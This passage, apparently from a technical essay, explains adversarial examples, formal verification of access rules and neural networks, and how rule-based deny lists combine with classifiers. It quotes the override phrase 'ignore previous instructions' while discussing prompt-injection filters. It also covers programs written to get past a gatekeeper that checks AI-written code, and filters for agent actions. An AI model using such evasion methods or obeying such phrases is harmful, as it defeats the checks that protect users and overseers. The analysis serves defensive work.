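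A region that extends in nearly every direction should be close to any given picture. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, each dimension it lacks adds one sixth to the expected squared distance from a random point. In Salvatore and colleagues' comparison of 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions, which fits this idea. The most robust networks' regions still had about 250 dimensions. In a few of these networks' classes, such as dogs and horses, some samples from the regions began to look like the animal.

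The two findings may partly measure the same thing, though. The sampling starts from noise and stops as soon as the network's confidence is high. If a small change is enough to reach that point, the samples will still be mostly noise, so they will vary in nearly every direction. A high number of dimensions may therefore be a sign of vulnerability rather than its cause.

### Useful features that people don't notice

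All these accounts treat adversarial examples as a kind of error. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that many of them exploit something true about the data. A feature here is any number *f*(*x*) that a network can compute from a picture. With two classes labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

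average of min over δ of [*y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.

Suppose the value of a fine pixel pattern averages 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs. If a permitted change to the image can shift that value by 2 in either direction, an attacker can lower the average for cats to −1.5, so that the pattern indicates a dog. Such a feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish it from a feature like ear shape, because both lower the average penalty.

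A non-robust feature, unlike the office-network shortcut, keeps predicting the right answer in new pictures of the same kind. It fails only when somebody alters it on purpose, so engineers running ordinary tests have no reason to remove it.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they chose a class at random, altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

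The new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after training on the normal pictures. Guessing gives 10%, and the network should have done little better than that if the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network. In a harder version, every class got a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". The visible features then consistently matched the wrong label, but the new network still scored 43.7%. It could have learned to recognize real cats only from the alterations.

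This would also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up similar features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that transferred attacks most often fooled the ones that had learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

The experiment shows that some adversarial examples contain real information about the classes, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues mention earlier work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. The adversarial examples in random networks also need another explanation, because those networks haven't learned any features.

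People can sometimes recognize the features. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging the alterations that many networks produce for the same picture. This largely cancels out the parts specific to each network, and recognizable shapes, such as a frog, can appear.

### Features that share the same space

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 connect non-robust features with superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Raising one of them by 1 then lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. In a network with thousands of features, an attacker could make small changes to many unrelated features so that the side effects add up on the one that determines the answer.

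Gorton and Lewis argued in 2025 that superposition may be a main cause of adversarial examples. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks have less of it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that this is because the training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to fit in. On an artificial dataset where the experimenters chose which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

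The evidence linking superposition to this vulnerability comes mostly from small models. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in one of them, and that a measure of superposition correlated with vulnerability at about 0.99. The evidence for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, uses a different, less direct measure. The review concludes that the formula for the attack alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

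These explanations are largely compatible. A network could learn non-robust features, pack them too tightly and respond to them almost linearly. Researchers have not yet settled how much each contributes in a large image classifier.

### Training on adversarial examples

The most successful practical defence, adversarial training, doesn't depend on which explanation is right. It lowers the average penalty after the worst permitted change to each training picture:

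minimise the average of max over |δ| ≤ ε of penalty(*x* + δ, *y*).

In practice, engineers alter pictures to fool the current version of the network, train it on those pictures with their correct labels, and repeat. For the linear classifier above, the worst change moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, which was 5.9, so this training tends to reduce that sum.

Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier originally misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. On this easy task, adversarial training also made the network slightly more accurate on clean digits.

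Many other defences turned out not to work. Some only made the gradient useless to the attacker, so that the standard attacks failed while the errors remained. Ford and colleagues wrote in 2019 that of hundreds of papers on defences, they knew of only one, on adversarial training, whose results a third party had confirmed. They suggested random noise as a simple check, because none of the failed defences they examined had improved accuracy on noisy pictures. (Randomised smoothing, another method from that period, comes with a proof.)

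Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under an attack of a stated type and size. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers usually run AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit, since a better attack might fool the network on more pictures.

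*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones to measure how much accuracy the robust models lose on clean pictures. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table shows the most robust model for each kind of test.

| Pictures | Permitted change | Models compared | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, attacked | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
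| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 30 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

In the first row, the robust model misclassifies about 13 times as many clean pictures as the best ordinary model, but the comparison is a little unfair because the two have different designs. Where Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinary network with an identical design, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate in the first test and 4.0 to 14.0 points less accurate in the others. The newest models compared date from 2024, so later ones may do better.

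Adversarial training also has a large benefit. One ordinary network in Salvatore and colleagues' experiments classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but none under attack. Even at 75.28% accuracy, though, the attack succeeds on about a quarter of the pictures, and an attacker who can choose the starting picture needs only one that works. Adversarial training makes successful attacks rarer but, unlike the PHP patch, doesn't eliminate them.

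If Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, we should expect some loss of accuracy, because the training keeps the network from using information that predicts the answer. The loss isn't always mathematically necessary. They describe an artificial dataset on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, though ordinary training doesn't find it.

The protection also covers only changes of the size used in training, and slightly larger ones can still succeed. As with the robust versions of CLIP, it can lower accuracy in other conditions. When Ford and colleagues severely reduced the contrast of CIFAR-10 pictures, an adversarially trained network got 55% right, compared with 85% for an ordinary one.

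### Robust classifiers and human judgement

A classifier that ignores changes people can't see might also classify pictures more the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the classifiers disagree, so that one might favour "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

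Each of the four classifiers agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, where chance is 50%. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers did no better than chance.

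The design of the test partly explains the 50%. The two classifiers always disagree, so every human choice matches exactly one of them, and their average score has to be 50%. None of the four did clearly better than its rivals, which is the informative result. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues found that a classifier whose predictions matched people's choices would have scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the same test.

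They also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to create the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, well above chance, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Much of the failure was therefore specific to the classifiers under attack, but not all of it was. Among the 17, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree noticeably more with people.

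This is less surprising because adversarial training keeps the answer constant within a small distance of each training picture, and the generated pictures could lie farther away. The training gives no direct guidance on where one class should end and another begin beyond that distance. Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers might come closer to human judgement, but nobody has yet tested this on ImageNet-scale pictures of the kind they used.

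## What can be proved about a rule, and what about a classifier?

Testing, whether with attacks or random requests, covers only the inputs tried, while a proof can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has thought of.

### Checking all requests at once

Amazon's cloud customers write sets of rules to control who can access their stored files. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, a tool that turns such a rule set into a logical formula. In one example, about a university course, rule set X lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Rule set Y lets everybody read anything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers.

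Let *p* be the person asking and *r* the file, and suppose all requests are requests to read. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule sets become

X: (*p* = student ∧ *r* = exam) ∨ (*p* = assistant ∧ (*r* = exam ∨ *r* = answers))

Y: (*r* is in the course folder) ∧ ¬(*p* = student ∧ *r* = answers).

To check whether Y permits everything that X permits, Zelkova looks for a counterexample, a request that makes X true and Y false. Any request that X permits is for a file in the course folder, so it meets the first half of Y. It could fail the second half only if a student asked for the answers, and X doesn't let students read those. So there is no counterexample, and this argument covers every possible name and file. But many requests make Y true and X false. For example, Y lets a stranger read the answers because its exception mentions only students, while X doesn't let a stranger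 read them.

Zelkova uses an SMT solver for this reasoning, a program that searches for values that make a formula true and can handle text, numbers and network addresses. To check a property, the customer writes it as another rule set that permits everything the property allows. For "files may be read only from the university's network", that rule set permits reading files from that network and all other actions from anywhere, since the property restricts only reading. If the customer's own rules permit anything more, the property fails.

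This can catch mistakes that are easy to miss when reading the rules. Backes and colleagues compare two rule sets for a message queue, both of which seem to accept messages only from a source called "mytopic". One uses an operator that checks the source only if the request includes one, so anybody who leaves the source out can send messages to the queue.

Wildcards, which let one rule match many file names, make the problem PSPACE-complete. All known methods for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs three solvers in parallel and returns "unknown" if they all run out of time. Access at Amazon can depend on several kinds of rule set at once. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a later tool that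 analyses them together.

### A language designed for proofs

Amazon later designed Cedar, a language for access rules, so that a solver could always analyse them. Cedar denies requests by default, lets prohibitions override permissions, and has no general loops. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the analysis on a small app for to-do lists. One rule lets any user create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. Suppose a programmer merges the two into a single rule that covers everybody except interns. The analysis finds a request that only the old rules permit, in which an intern called Aaron asks to see his own lists. The programmer can then narrow the exception so that it only stops interns from creating lists, and run the check again.

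Aaron's case is equivalent to a negative flip, but the Cedar analysis searches every possible request and every possible arrangement of users and teams, not just the requests engineers have collected.

Cutler and colleagues proved that their translation into formulas is sound and complete, so the solver finds a difference between two rule sets exactly when there is one. Nested teams made this difficult. If team A belongs to team B, B can't belong to A, but unless the formulas include this condition, the solver may report a counterexample that could never occur. Imposing the condition on all teams would fix that but make the problem undecidable, meaning that no program could always answer it correctly in finite time. Cutler and colleagues noticed that any particular rule refers to only a few users and teams, so it is enough to impose the condition on those. Translating and solving a question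 took 75.1 milliseconds on average. In 2025, AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced open-source tools for running such checks.

These proofs are about a mathematical model of Cedar, and a separate program answers real requests. The developers compare the two by giving both the same random inputs, and this testing had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. A proof about the rules also doesn't help if the personnel data are out of date or an intruder bypasses them.

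### Rights that spread

Zelkova and Cedar analyse rules that stay fixed during the analysis. Analysis is harder when users can change each other's rights. Suppose the owner of a file may let others read it and may also make them owners. If Lena can't read the payroll file today, the analysis must still determine whether some sequence of permitted changes could give her access.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), studied the access matrix, a grid of subjects and objects. Their model allows commands that test some cells and then add or remove rights or create new rows and columns. They proved that no program can determine, for every such system, whether a subject can ever acquire a given right.

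Their proof uses the access matrix to simulate a computer. The cells along the diagonal serve as its memory, the rights in them serve as symbols, and each command carries out one step of a computation. The commands grant the right in question if and only if the computation stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine for every computation whether it will stop, so no program can determine for every matrix whether the right will leak.

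Harrison and colleagues also showed that the question is decidable in restricted cases. (Tripunitara and Li later reported two errors in the paper, including one in a proof about a restricted case, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.) According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system whose security a program can determine in time proportional to the system's size. An owner who wants a guarantee can therefore choose a system with simpler ways of passing on rights.

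### Programs that no rulebook can clear

The same obstacle appears when the thing being judged is a program. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it may run. The gatekeeper has a rulebook, and a machine must be able to check the evidence for every verdict in finite time. One requirement is that a program never perform a certain forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe.

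A program can carry out some other computation and open the safe if that computation ever stops. Such a program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A rulebook that certified all the safe programs and no unsafe ones could therefore be used to identify every computation that never stops, which Turing's result rules out. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, the program searches the even numbers from 4 upward for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Certifying that program would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which is an open problem.

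Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because running one for long enough reveals the violation. But if the requirement is that a program's output must not depend on a secret, or that the program must eventually answer every input, no rulebook can confirm all the violations or all the compliant programs.

A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem. For any rulebook that makes no mistakes, Pérez-Acle constructs a harmless program, about as long as the rulebook, that the rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a valid certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would open the safe and the rulebook would have made a mistake. So the rulebook never certifies it, the search never succeeds, and the program is harmless.

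The limit also applies to a classifier that flips coins. Suppose one gave the right verdict with a probability of at least two thirds on every program. A second program could then try the possible sequences of coin flips, adding up the probability of each verdict until one total passed one half. That verdict would always be right, so the second program would judge every case correctly without flipping coins, which is impossible. The result doesn't rule out a classifier that is right about nearly all the programs people actually write.

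Such programs may rarely cause trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among those whose behaviour he could determine, running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one. The difficult programs are those that somebody writes to get past the gatekeeper.

A time limit makes the question decidable. If programs may run for at most *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run each one for that long. It can't always decide much faster, because an opponent can write a program that runs the gatekeeper's check on itself and then does the opposite of what the check predicts. A much faster check would leave the program enough time to do this, so the prediction would be wrong.

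In practice, a gatekeeper can admit only the programs it can prove safe and refuse the rest, as the Linux kernel does with small extension programs. This is default deny applied to proofs, and it means some safe programs never run. Cedar's designers accepted a similar restriction by leaving general loops out of the language. Without them, nobody can write a Cedar rule that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and the theorem doesn't apply to Cedar.

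### Turning a network into a formula

A typical image classifier has no endless loops either. It performs a fixed number of multiplications, additions and ReLU operations, which replace negative numbers with zero. A verifier can therefore translate it into a formula, much as Zelkova does with rules. The verifier usually checks whether any image within distance ε of a given one gets a different label.

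Each ReLU unit has two possible states, depending on whether its input is negative, and exact verification considers both. For any one combination of states, the network is linear and a solver can handle it easily. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Their solver, Reluplex, rules out many combinations without trying them, and they used it on 300-unit networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft.

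Approximate verification is much faster because it calculates a range for each unit. Suppose a tiny network takes a number *x* between −1 and 1 and computes

*z* = ReLU(*x* + 1) − ReLU(*x*) + 0.5,

and we want to prove that *z* is always positive. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so *z* is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5, or −0.5. This isn't enough for a proof. The calculation is too pessimistic, because it combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second, and no single *x* produces both.

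Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If *x* is negative, the second unit's output is zero and *z* equals *x* + 1.5, which is at least 0.5. Otherwise *z* equals 1.5. Modern verifiers combine the two approaches by calculating ranges first, then splitting only the cases still undecided. An approximate verifier that finds no proof leaves the question open, but it never certifies a false statement.

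α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, can handle some convolutional networks with millions of weights, but the vision-language models that Saxena and colleagues tested have billions. What a verifier can prove also depends on the network's design and training, so engineers often train networks to be easy to verify, which lowers their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per value, the network SortNet reached a certified accuracy of about 40% in 2022, but it classified only about 55% of unaltered pictures correctly. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison classified 75.28% correctly under attack, but that accuracy is not certified.

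### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without looking inside the network, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard form in 2019. It replaces a classifier *f* with a new one, *g*, that takes a vote:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Run *f* on all the copies.
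3. Return the class that *f* chose most often.

Suppose *f* gives the winning class on a fraction *p* of all possible noisy copies, with *p* above one half. Then *g* returns the same class for every picture within a distance of

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution and distance means the length of the change. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

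To see why, suppose an attacker moves the picture by a distance *d*. The noisy copies move with it, and some of them may cross into a region where *f* gives another answer. The vote changes fastest if that region lies behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In this worst case, the winning class's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ).

A move of 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to 91%. The share falls to one half at a distance of 1.16, and the winner can't change at any shorter distance. Ford and colleagues used the same formula for *R* to calculate the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error, but here the vote can still be correct when some of the copies are misclassified.

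| Share of noisy copies in the winning class | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

Nobody can run *f* on every possible noisy copy, so Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 random ones per picture and calculated a lower limit for *p* that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if *f* gives the same answer on all 100,000, the radius can't exceed 3.8σ. The certificate is therefore partly statistical, but it has an advantage over the error rate Omar measured on past requests, because the owner generates the noise. This makes the samples independent and ensures they come from the right distribution, even after a merger.

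More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the right answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised the share certified at 0.5 to 71% by using an image-generating network to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it.

A radius of 1.16 is small for pictures of this size. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values, alters each by about three quarters of a brightness step. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the radius. The certificate doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, and it covers a rotated picture only if the rotation changes the pixel values very little.

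The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If *f* labels 99% of the noisy copies of a dog "ostrich", then "ostrich" gets a certificate with a radius of 1.16. *Certified accuracy* counts only correct answers, but researchers need pictures that people have labelled to calculate it. For a new picture, the owner knows that no change smaller than the radius could have altered the answer, which is useful if somebody may have tampered with the picture. The owner still has to rely on ordinary testing to judge whether the original answer was correct.

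### Probabilistic robustness

A worst-case guarantee may be more than an application needs. A camera on a delivery robot has to cope with rain and sensor noise, which don't search for the network's weakest point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, study a less demanding property, probabilistic robustness. For an input *x* with the right label *y*, it is

P(*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*),

where δ is a random change of limited size. A network could have a single adversarial example near a picture and fail the worst-case test, yet be right on 99.99% of the random changes.

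This places probabilistic robustness between accuracy on clean pictures and a guarantee against every small change. Engineers can estimate it for a network of any size by sampling. If 3,000 random changes to a picture produce no errors, the failure rate for that picture is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The result depends on the chosen distribution of changes. An estimate made with uniform noise may not hold for rain, and an opponent who picks δ on purpose isn't drawing from any such distribution.

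Zhang and colleagues compared 229 trained networks on seven datasets. Adversarial training usually gave better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for that purpose, and it also protected against deliberate attacks. The specially designed methods kept more accuracy on clean pictures, and their results on training pictures carried over better to new ones. But they protected less well against attacks, so an owner who expects attackers can't rely on a high probabilistic robustness score.

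### Certificates against estimates

Scrivens (2026) makes a much stronger claim for proofs in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. He considers an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own weights, and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Scrivens argues that a verifier provides a certificate while a classifier provides only a statistical estimate, and that this difference becomes enormous over many proposals.

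His argument starts from the overlap between safe and unsafe changes. Suppose the classifier's scores for the two kinds follow bell curves whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart. If the gate must judge *N* proposals and the false accept rates may add up to at most *B*, the best classifier accepts a safe change with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ).

With a million proposals, *B* = 1 and Δ = 1, this is 0.000087, so even if every proposal were safe, the classifier would accept only about 87 of them. Scrivens also proves that if the false accept rate must fall quickly enough, for instance in proportion to 1/*n*² at step *n*, the expected number of accepted improvements stays finite however long the system runs. He acknowledges that the proof fails for some slower schedules.

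His verifier starts from a controller that engineers have already checked, such as one that steers a vehicle past obstacles on a list of test routes. Let *m* be its smallest distance from any obstacle. Let *L* be a limit on how far the path can shift when the controller's parameters change by one unit. The verifier accepts any new controller whose parameters lie within

*r* = *m*/*L*

of the old ones. If the margin is 2 metres and the path shifts by at most 10 metres per unit, *r* is 0.2. A controller inside this ball can't hit an obstacle on those routes, so the verifier makes no false accepts. If it accepts half of all safe changes, it accepts 500,000 out of a million.

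The formula for the classifier is correct, but its result depends heavily on Δ, the separation between the two curves. For access requests, with error rates of 1% each, the curves were 4.65 apart. At that separation and with the same risk budget, a classifier would accept about 459,000 of a million safe changes, nearly as many as the verifier. Scrivens reports separations of 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical systems, where a classifier would accept one or two. So the limit may be severe for the systems he has in mind, but it isn't a general property of classifiers.

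The comparison is also unequal because the classifier receives only a short summary of the new parameters, while the verifier receives all of them and a safe controller to compare them with. Scrivens's theorem assumes that any set of inputs that safe changes produce with nonzero probability can also come from unsafe changes. The verifier's ball contains only safe changes, so the assumption fails for a gate that can check whether a change is inside the ball. If the classifier also received the distance from the safe controller as a feature, it could apply the threshold *r* to that distance and make no false accepts either.

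Some of the verifier's certificates themselves rest on estimates. In an experiment with the language model GPT-2, Scrivens defined a change as safe if it kept the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, below twice its previous level. He estimated *L* from 100 random directions and multiplied the estimate by five. The true *L* has to cover the worst direction, which random sampling could easily miss in a space of 147,456 dimensions. Scrivens therefore calls the GPT-2 result conditional. For smaller systems, with up to 17,408 parameters, he calculates the limit mathematically.

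The GPT-2 experiment adds little evidence about the formula. With a margin of 16.31 and an *L* of 0.168, *m*/*L* gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the original parameters, so the cap determined which changes the verifier accepted. All 50 changes he tested inside the ball were safe, but by the rule of three, this only puts the failure rate below about 6%. Of 100 changes outside the ball, 92 were also safe, and the verifier would have rejected them all.

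The distinction between kinds of evidence still holds. A proof covers every case in a stated set, as long as its assumptions hold, while a test estimates an average over cases like those in the sample. But this doesn't divide verifiers from classifiers as sharply as Scrivens suggests. A classifier with randomised smoothing can have a certificate, and a large hand-written program such as PHP may have little more than test results behind it.

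### Properties nobody can write down

Every proof so far needed a stated property. Owners of access rules can usually write one because it uses the same terms as the rules. For example, "Nobody outside finance can read the payroll" refers to a department, an action and a file, as do the rules meant to enforce it.

This still takes some skill. Amazon wanted to warn customers whose files were open to the public, and first had to define "public". *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that access counts as public if it extends beyond a small set of trusted accounts, networks or users. Counting every internet address as a separate entity could make a private rule set look public, so addresses needed special treatment. *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, which describes another Amazon tool, notes that few customers can write formal properties. The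 tool therefore works out what the existing rules allow, and the customer says which of those findings are intended. Omar might not be able to write a formula, but he can recognize that an outside account shouldn't be able to read the payroll.

Some neural networks also have inputs with clear meanings. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified take distances, angles and speeds, so engineers could write a property such as "if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, don't advise that the way is clear". For the small payroll classifier, we can prove that nobody outside finance gets in with fewer than four finance files. If we tried to prove that nobody outside finance ever gets in, the verifier would return Lena's case as a counterexample. Engineers could in principle check the same property in an access-control network if it received each user's department as a feature.

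A pedestrian detector receives only pixel values. Its owner wants to prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever the picture contains one, but nobody knows how to write "the picture contains a pedestrian" as a formula. Pedestrians may be half hidden behind a parked car, pushing a bicycle or sitting in a wheelchair, while a life-size photograph of a person on a bus shelter doesn't count. People can label examples, but a finite set of labels leaves out most of the pictures the proof should cover. If a second network were used to define "pedestrian", the proof would show only that the two networks agree, including where both are wrong.

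Researchers verify that a detector's answer stays the same for all pictures close to a given one, partly because they can state that property without defining a pedestrian. They need only choose a distance and assume that changes smaller than it don't alter the right answer. A complete definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels would allow a much stronger proof, but engineers who had that definition could run it as the detector instead of training a network.

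## How can rules and classifiers be combined?

Omar can write down who may read the payroll because the company makes that decision and knows who works there. Nobody can write a similar list for spam, since it would have to include messages that spammers haven't written yet. Abuse and malicious intent are also hard to list, because the same sentence can be a joke between friends or a threat. Classifiers help here because they learn from examples and don't need a complete description.

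People still try to write rules for such cases, usually about a feature that often accompanies what they want to stop. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against one such rule in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Attackers who want to hijack a language model sometimes write "ignore previous instructions", and a filter can block every text that contains those words. The filter will match the words without error, but this exactness doesn't make it safer, because the words are the wrong feature to test for and an attacker can rephrase the request in endless ways.

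Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested such rules on AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and use other software. A set of 174 text patterns checked each action before the agent could carry it out. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two collections that their developers had used to tune or extend the rules. They missed 46 of 87 in a third collection, which involved cloud services and similar systems that the rules didn't cover. When Yang added a language model as a judge, the rules and the judge together missed between one and seven of the 87, depending on the judge and on whether referring an action to a person counted as stopping it.

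### A deny list that overrides the classifier

Suppose the company lets a classifier decide most requests but never wants anyone outside the company to read the payroll. It can put a short written deny list after the classifier, an arrangement that Sarghaleh and Hazrati call a shield. If *H* is the set of requests on the list and *a* is the classifier's answer, the final answer is

deny, if the request is in *H*; *a*, otherwise.

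No request in *H* can get through, even if an attacker has taken over the classifier. The shield doesn't affect any other request, so if Lena's request isn't in *H* and the classifier grants it, she still reads the payroll.

This guarantee assumes that the shield runs on every request and receives the right facts about it. If the facts may be wrong, the share of listed requests that get through can be as high as the share the shield fails to recognize. In one simulation, Sarghaleh and Hazrati removed some of the facts, and the shield failed to recognize 59.8% of the listed requests. An ordinary classifier refused most of these, so only 2.8% of listed requests got through. With a classifier that approved every request, all 59.8% got through. A shield that refused whenever a fact was missing would block these requests, but it would also cause more false rejects.

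### An audit of deny lists

The shield is only as good as its list. Somebody usually writes the list by reading a description of the policy and turning each prohibition into a clause. Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested how well this works on all five policies in ABAC Lab, a public collection. They called a clause unsound if it refused any request that the policy grants, and they checked every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy. (This is policy verification, applied to the deny list.)

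The researchers separated clauses that restate an explicit restriction from clauses that infer one from a permission. For example, "The author of an item can read it" doesn't mean that nobody else can. Only two of the five policies, E-Document and Workforce, contained explicit restrictions. One of the researchers and three language models each wrote clauses for all five policies. The models had seen neither the formal rules nor the results.

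| Writer | Unsound clauses, from explicit restrictions | E-Document grants withheld | Workforce grants withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 16 of 23 | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 70.2% | 78.0% |

Between 50% and 70% of the clauses in the first column of results were unsound. The last two columns show how many of the requests that each policy grants would have been refused if the company had used a writer's list unchecked. After Sarghaleh and Hazrati removed the unsound clauses, the lists refused no requests that the policies grant.

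Most of the writers' mistakes came from the word "only". In E-Document, one sentence lets only the sales department send, view or search invoices. All four writers turned this into a clause that refuses other departments, but a later rule lets auditors at the same bank read invoices. The "only" applied to one part of the document, but the policy grants a request if any of its rules permits it. Other rules granted 97% of the requests that the unsound clauses wrongly refused. Limiting each clause to the organisation it was written for repaired just 11 of 79 unsound clauses, because most of the conflicts were with rules elsewhere in the same document, and this limit doesn't resolve those.

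Of the 113 clauses that the language models wrote, 12 matched no request. One of these restricts registered private receivers of documents, but all 16 private receivers in the data are unregistered. Such a clause can't refuse anything the policy grants, so it passes the soundness check but protects nothing. The check should therefore also count the requests that each clause matches.

Sarghaleh and Hazrati then combined the researcher's lists with a classifier, which they had trained on data with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong:

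| | E-Document, false accepts | E-Document, false rejects | Workforce, false accepts | Workforce, false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 30.3% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| With checked list | 28.4% | 5.8% | 16.4% | 3.1% |
| With unchecked list | 8.0% | 53.8% | 15.8% | 58.0% |

An owner who looked only at false accepts would choose the unchecked list, even though it refuses more than half of all legitimate requests. Employees would complain, but the list's wrongful refusals would look the same as the classifier's, so engineers might retrain the classifier and leave the list alone.

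The checked list reduced false accepts only slightly on E-Document because it covers 4.2% of possible requests. Within that 4.2%, the classifier alone granted 41% of requests, and the shield stopped all of them. An overall false accept rate of 28.4% would still be unacceptable for a payroll system.

Two policies and four writers can't show how common unsound clauses are, and no practising administrators took part. The check also needs the complete policy in a form that a computer can evaluate. A company that trained a classifier because nobody had written its policy down couldn't run the check. The company could compare each clause with a sample of requests whose right answers it knows, but this may miss many unsound clauses. If a clause wrongly refuses 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none of them about half the time.

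### Prose rules that no control enforces

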